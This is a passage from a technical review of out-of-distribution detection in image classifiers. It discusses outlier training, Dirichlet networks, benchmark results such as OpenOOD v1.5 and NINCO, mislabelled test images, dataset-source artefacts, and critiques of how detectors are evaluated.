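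Such an algorithm can include a fixed set of outliers or a generator, so the impossibility results also apply to outlier training. Training on outliers improves detection of some OOD distributions without any guarantee for the rest. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, which requires the same amount of data to suffice in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount vary. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, but a designer who does not know which case applies also does not know how much data is enough.

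### The same network with different outliers

In the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) tested how much the choice of outliers matters for a Dirichlet network. Corbière trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the reverse-KL loss of Malinin and Gales and changed only the source of the outliers. Corbière used mutual information as the score, and the OOD test images apparently came from TinyImageNet.

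| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.926 |
| LSUN | 0.829 |
| None | 0.806 |
| SVHN | 0.785 |

Training with house-number images as outliers made detection worse than training with no outliers, and scene images improved it only slightly. Only the CIFAR-100 outliers reliably lowered the Dirichlet strength on out-of-distribution images that the network had not trained on. This result agrees with Lee and colleagues' experiment on seen and unseen outliers, although their experiment used softmax outputs.

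Part of the difficulty is that mutual information, as a score, relies on unfamiliar inputs having a low strength, which training without suitable outliers does not ensure. Corbière proposed another score, KLoS, the KL divergence from the network's Dirichlet to a typical Dirichlet for the predicted class. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the typical Dirichlet has a parameter of 101 for that class and 1 for every other. KLoS is therefore high when an input's strength is far above or far below the usual value. Without any outliers in training, KLoS reached an AUROC of 0.854 on TinyImageNet, higher than mutual information achieved with LSUN or SVHN outliers.

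### Real outliers, generated outliers and none

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules. It kept the classes in the training outliers, validation outliers and OOD tests separate, which the first version of the benchmark had not done. It also divided the OOD tests into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near tests are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far tests are digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, "near" means the datasets on which existing detectors perform worst.

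The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator as its detector. The real outliers are photographs from other ImageNet classes.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | none | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
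| Energy | none | 0.876 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| OpenGAN | generated | 0.537 | 0.660 | 0.598 | 0.732 |
| VOS | generated | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| NPOS | generated | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Outlier exposure | real | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

VOS samples its outliers in feature space and scores inputs by their energy, so the energy row is its natural baseline. The two rows are almost identical, so any gain is far smaller than the gains Du and colleagues reported in their own tests. NPOS had the best result in the table on the far ImageNet-200 tests but did worse than plain softmax on the near ones. The benchmark does not include Dream-OOD or BOOD, so it does not show how well diffusion-generated outliers would do under these rules.

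Real outliers helped most on the near tests. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near tests. Both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, though of different classes. On the far ImageNet-200 tests, outlier exposure did slightly worse than softmax. Zhang and colleagues did not train with outliers on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap with the test data.

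On ImageNet-1k, methods that used no outliers gave the best results. The highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.822, came from a network trained on mixtures of altered training images, with a scoring rule that modifies the network's activations at test time. Altering the training images seems to help the network rely more on image content and less on incidental patterns.

### Familiar objects in the test sets

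A detector can also be marked wrong for correctly recognizing a known object in an OOD test image. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) searched 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet-1k OOD test sets for objects that belong to the dataset's 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places (a collection of scenes), 41.6% of those from SSB-hard (a near-OOD test in OpenOOD v1.5), and 25.6% of the texture images. Some labels overlap with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other cases, the object appears incidentally. For example, many of the texture images labelled "striped" show zebras.

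This limits even a perfect detector's score. On SSB-hard, it would rank the 41.6% of images with known objects no differently from ordinary ID images, so its AUROC would be only about 0.79. At the 95% setting, it would accept more than half of the Places images. The errors also favour weaker networks. One photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, has oranges in the background. A strong network failed on this image because it recognised the oranges with high confidence, while a weaker one succeeded because its guess, "squirrel monkey", had low confidence.

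Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked by hand that none contained ImageNet-1k objects. When they removed images of such objects from the older test sets, the share of images that detectors accepted as familiar fell by more than half in some cases, and the differences between detectors grew. They also made simple synthetic images like those a failing camera might produce. A surprising number of detectors accepted these, including some that did well on photographs.

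The opposite labelling problem affects Corbière's results. The thesis uses STL-10, another small photograph collection, as an OOD test for CIFAR-10 and describes its classes as different from CIFAR-10's. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The best AUROC in the thesis was only 0.685, but a higher score would mostly show that the network rejects aeroplanes and cats because they come from another collection.

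Detectors still accept many unfamiliar images in cleaner tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD as a manually curated set. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1k. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on it. At the 95% setting, ResNet-50, a common network of moderate size, accepted 77.4% of the images when the score was the largest softmax probability. A much larger network with internet-scale pretraining accepted 56.2% with the same score and 44.8% with its best score. These rates are similar to the 2026 results of Rozumnyi and colleagues, whose best detector accepted just over half of the unknown objects in a different hand-checked set.

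### Cues from the source of an image

The ideal score $r$ uses every difference between the training outliers and the ID images. If a generator leaves a slight blur or a regular pattern in all its images, the network can separate them perfectly from the ID images by this trace alone, without learning anything about their content. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this happen when they used noisy copies of ID images as outliers and the network memorised the noise pattern.

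Real photographs can have the same effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with OpenImages outliers, the separate two-way classifier rejected almost every OpenImages photograph but accepted 65.8% of Tiny Images. Both collections show many kinds of objects, so content is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But Tiny Images went through the same processing as CIFAR-10, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise where an image came from. This would also explain why CIFAR-100 outliers worked so well in Corbière's test. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share a source, so a network can tell them apart only by what the images show. Corbière also suspects that the common source helped.

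Test images can also carry such traces. Zhang and colleagues excluded two widely used sets of shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. Much of the evidence for outlier training since 2017 comes from shrunken images from these collections, so some of it may reflect the resizing. The LSUN classroom images, which every outlier-trained detector in the OpenImages experiment rejected completely, had also been resized.

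A simple control for diffusion models would be to generate ordinary pictures of the known classes, which a classifier trained on generated outliers should accept. If the classifier rejected them, it would have learned to detect the diffusion model's images. The control would also test the classifier on real photographs of unknown classes, which it should reject. These photographs would come from the same source as the training data, as CIFAR-100 images do for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

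Test-like data can also enter through tuning or pretraining. Lee and colleagues chose their settings using images from each test source. OpenOOD v1.5 is stricter, but its validation outliers are held-out classes of TinyImageNet or held-out images from a collection that also supplies a far test. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but nearly the same accuracy on the known classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes.

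### Known classes that look different

Rejecting an image under covariate shift may be the wrong response. A driving system, for instance, cannot hand over control whenever it rains.

Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID side of the test to measure how detectors treat them. The added images were ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, renderings of the known classes in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-1k, the near-OOD AUROC of the largest softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.1, because the detectors had been treating an altered appearance as a sign of an unknown class.

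This measure is too strict in one respect, because it counts rejecting an image as a false alarm even if the classifier would get it wrong. Such rejections are useful, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the combined set. Corbière made the opposite choice in a test with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. That test used an odd standard for a thesis about driving, since accepting a corrupted image counts as an error even if the classifier labels it correctly.

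A better test would reward a system for answering when it is right and abstaining when it is wrong. Corbière's test on clean images does this by requiring a detector to accept correct predictions and reject both mistakes and OOD inputs. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with no training outliers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.780 and the largest probability had 0.818. A small extra network that learned to predict KLoS for the true class reached 0.932. Scores that measure only the strength of a Dirichlet do badly here because they ignore confusion between known classes.

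Training on outliers can also reduce classification accuracy. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without outlier exposure, using photographs from other ImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most semantic-shift tests, though not on MNIST. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images, which were corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of the same classes from two other collections.

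The size of this loss needs confirmation. Li and colleagues also found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, although they largely used the code and settings of Zhang and colleagues, who had measured a drop of only 0.4 percentage points. Batch normalisation, which Shen and colleagues blamed for poor results with outliers, may play a part. The source of the outliers may also matter. Both of the other collections contain many shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to be unsure about such images, but this would not explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

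It is unclear whether generated outliers do similar harm. NPOS, which uses outliers in feature space, barely changed accuracy on corrupted images. Outlier images could have a larger effect because they change how the whole network processes its inputs. Artificial corruptions are only a rough substitute for a real shift such as a move to a new hospital, where the scanner, the patients and the frequency of each disease may all change at once.

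The adversarial tests of early evidential networks used only attacks that alter an image to cause a wrong prediction. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) adds attacks on the uncertainty estimates, which make Dirichlet networks confident on out-of-distribution inputs or uncertain on in-distribution ones. Networks with standard training were not robust to either kind of attack, and their uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify correct predictions or adversarial examples.

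### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and benchmarks cannot fix detectors built on a classifier of the known classes. These detectors measure how unsure the classifier is of the label, or how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. A common feature-distance score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. To find how well the features of larger networks could separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both. Its AUROC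 on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95 even for the largest network. They regard the shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 as an error that no score computed from those features can remove.

Label uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity because it can be high on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This supports the original reason for using Dirichlet outputs, which was to distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues did not test evidential networks, but the argument about features applies to those networks too.

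They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a solution. With unlimited ID data, no uncertainty remains about a Bayesian model's weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. Their argument is in tension with Bengs and colleagues' requirement that uncertainty shrink as data accumulate. But the argument holds only if the ID data determine the model's predictions everywhere. In the experiment, only a linear last layer was Bayesian, and enough data fix all its weights. A more flexible model's uncertainty could vanish near the training data and remain elsewhere.

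The criticism also applies to density models. When Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet features, the version that described the ID features best was the worst at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They explain that a low density under the ID distribution does not by itself make an input more likely to be OOD. That likelihood depends on the ratio of the ID and OOD densities, and therefore on what the OOD inputs are like.

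Li and colleagues therefore call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. An analysis by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues had partly addressed this three years earlier. Detectors trained on outliers already estimate this probability, but for the distribution of their training outliers. The probability has no definite value until someone specifies the other distribution.

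Li and colleagues accept that adding a class for "anything else" is the most natural remedy if its examples represent the inputs the system will receive. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
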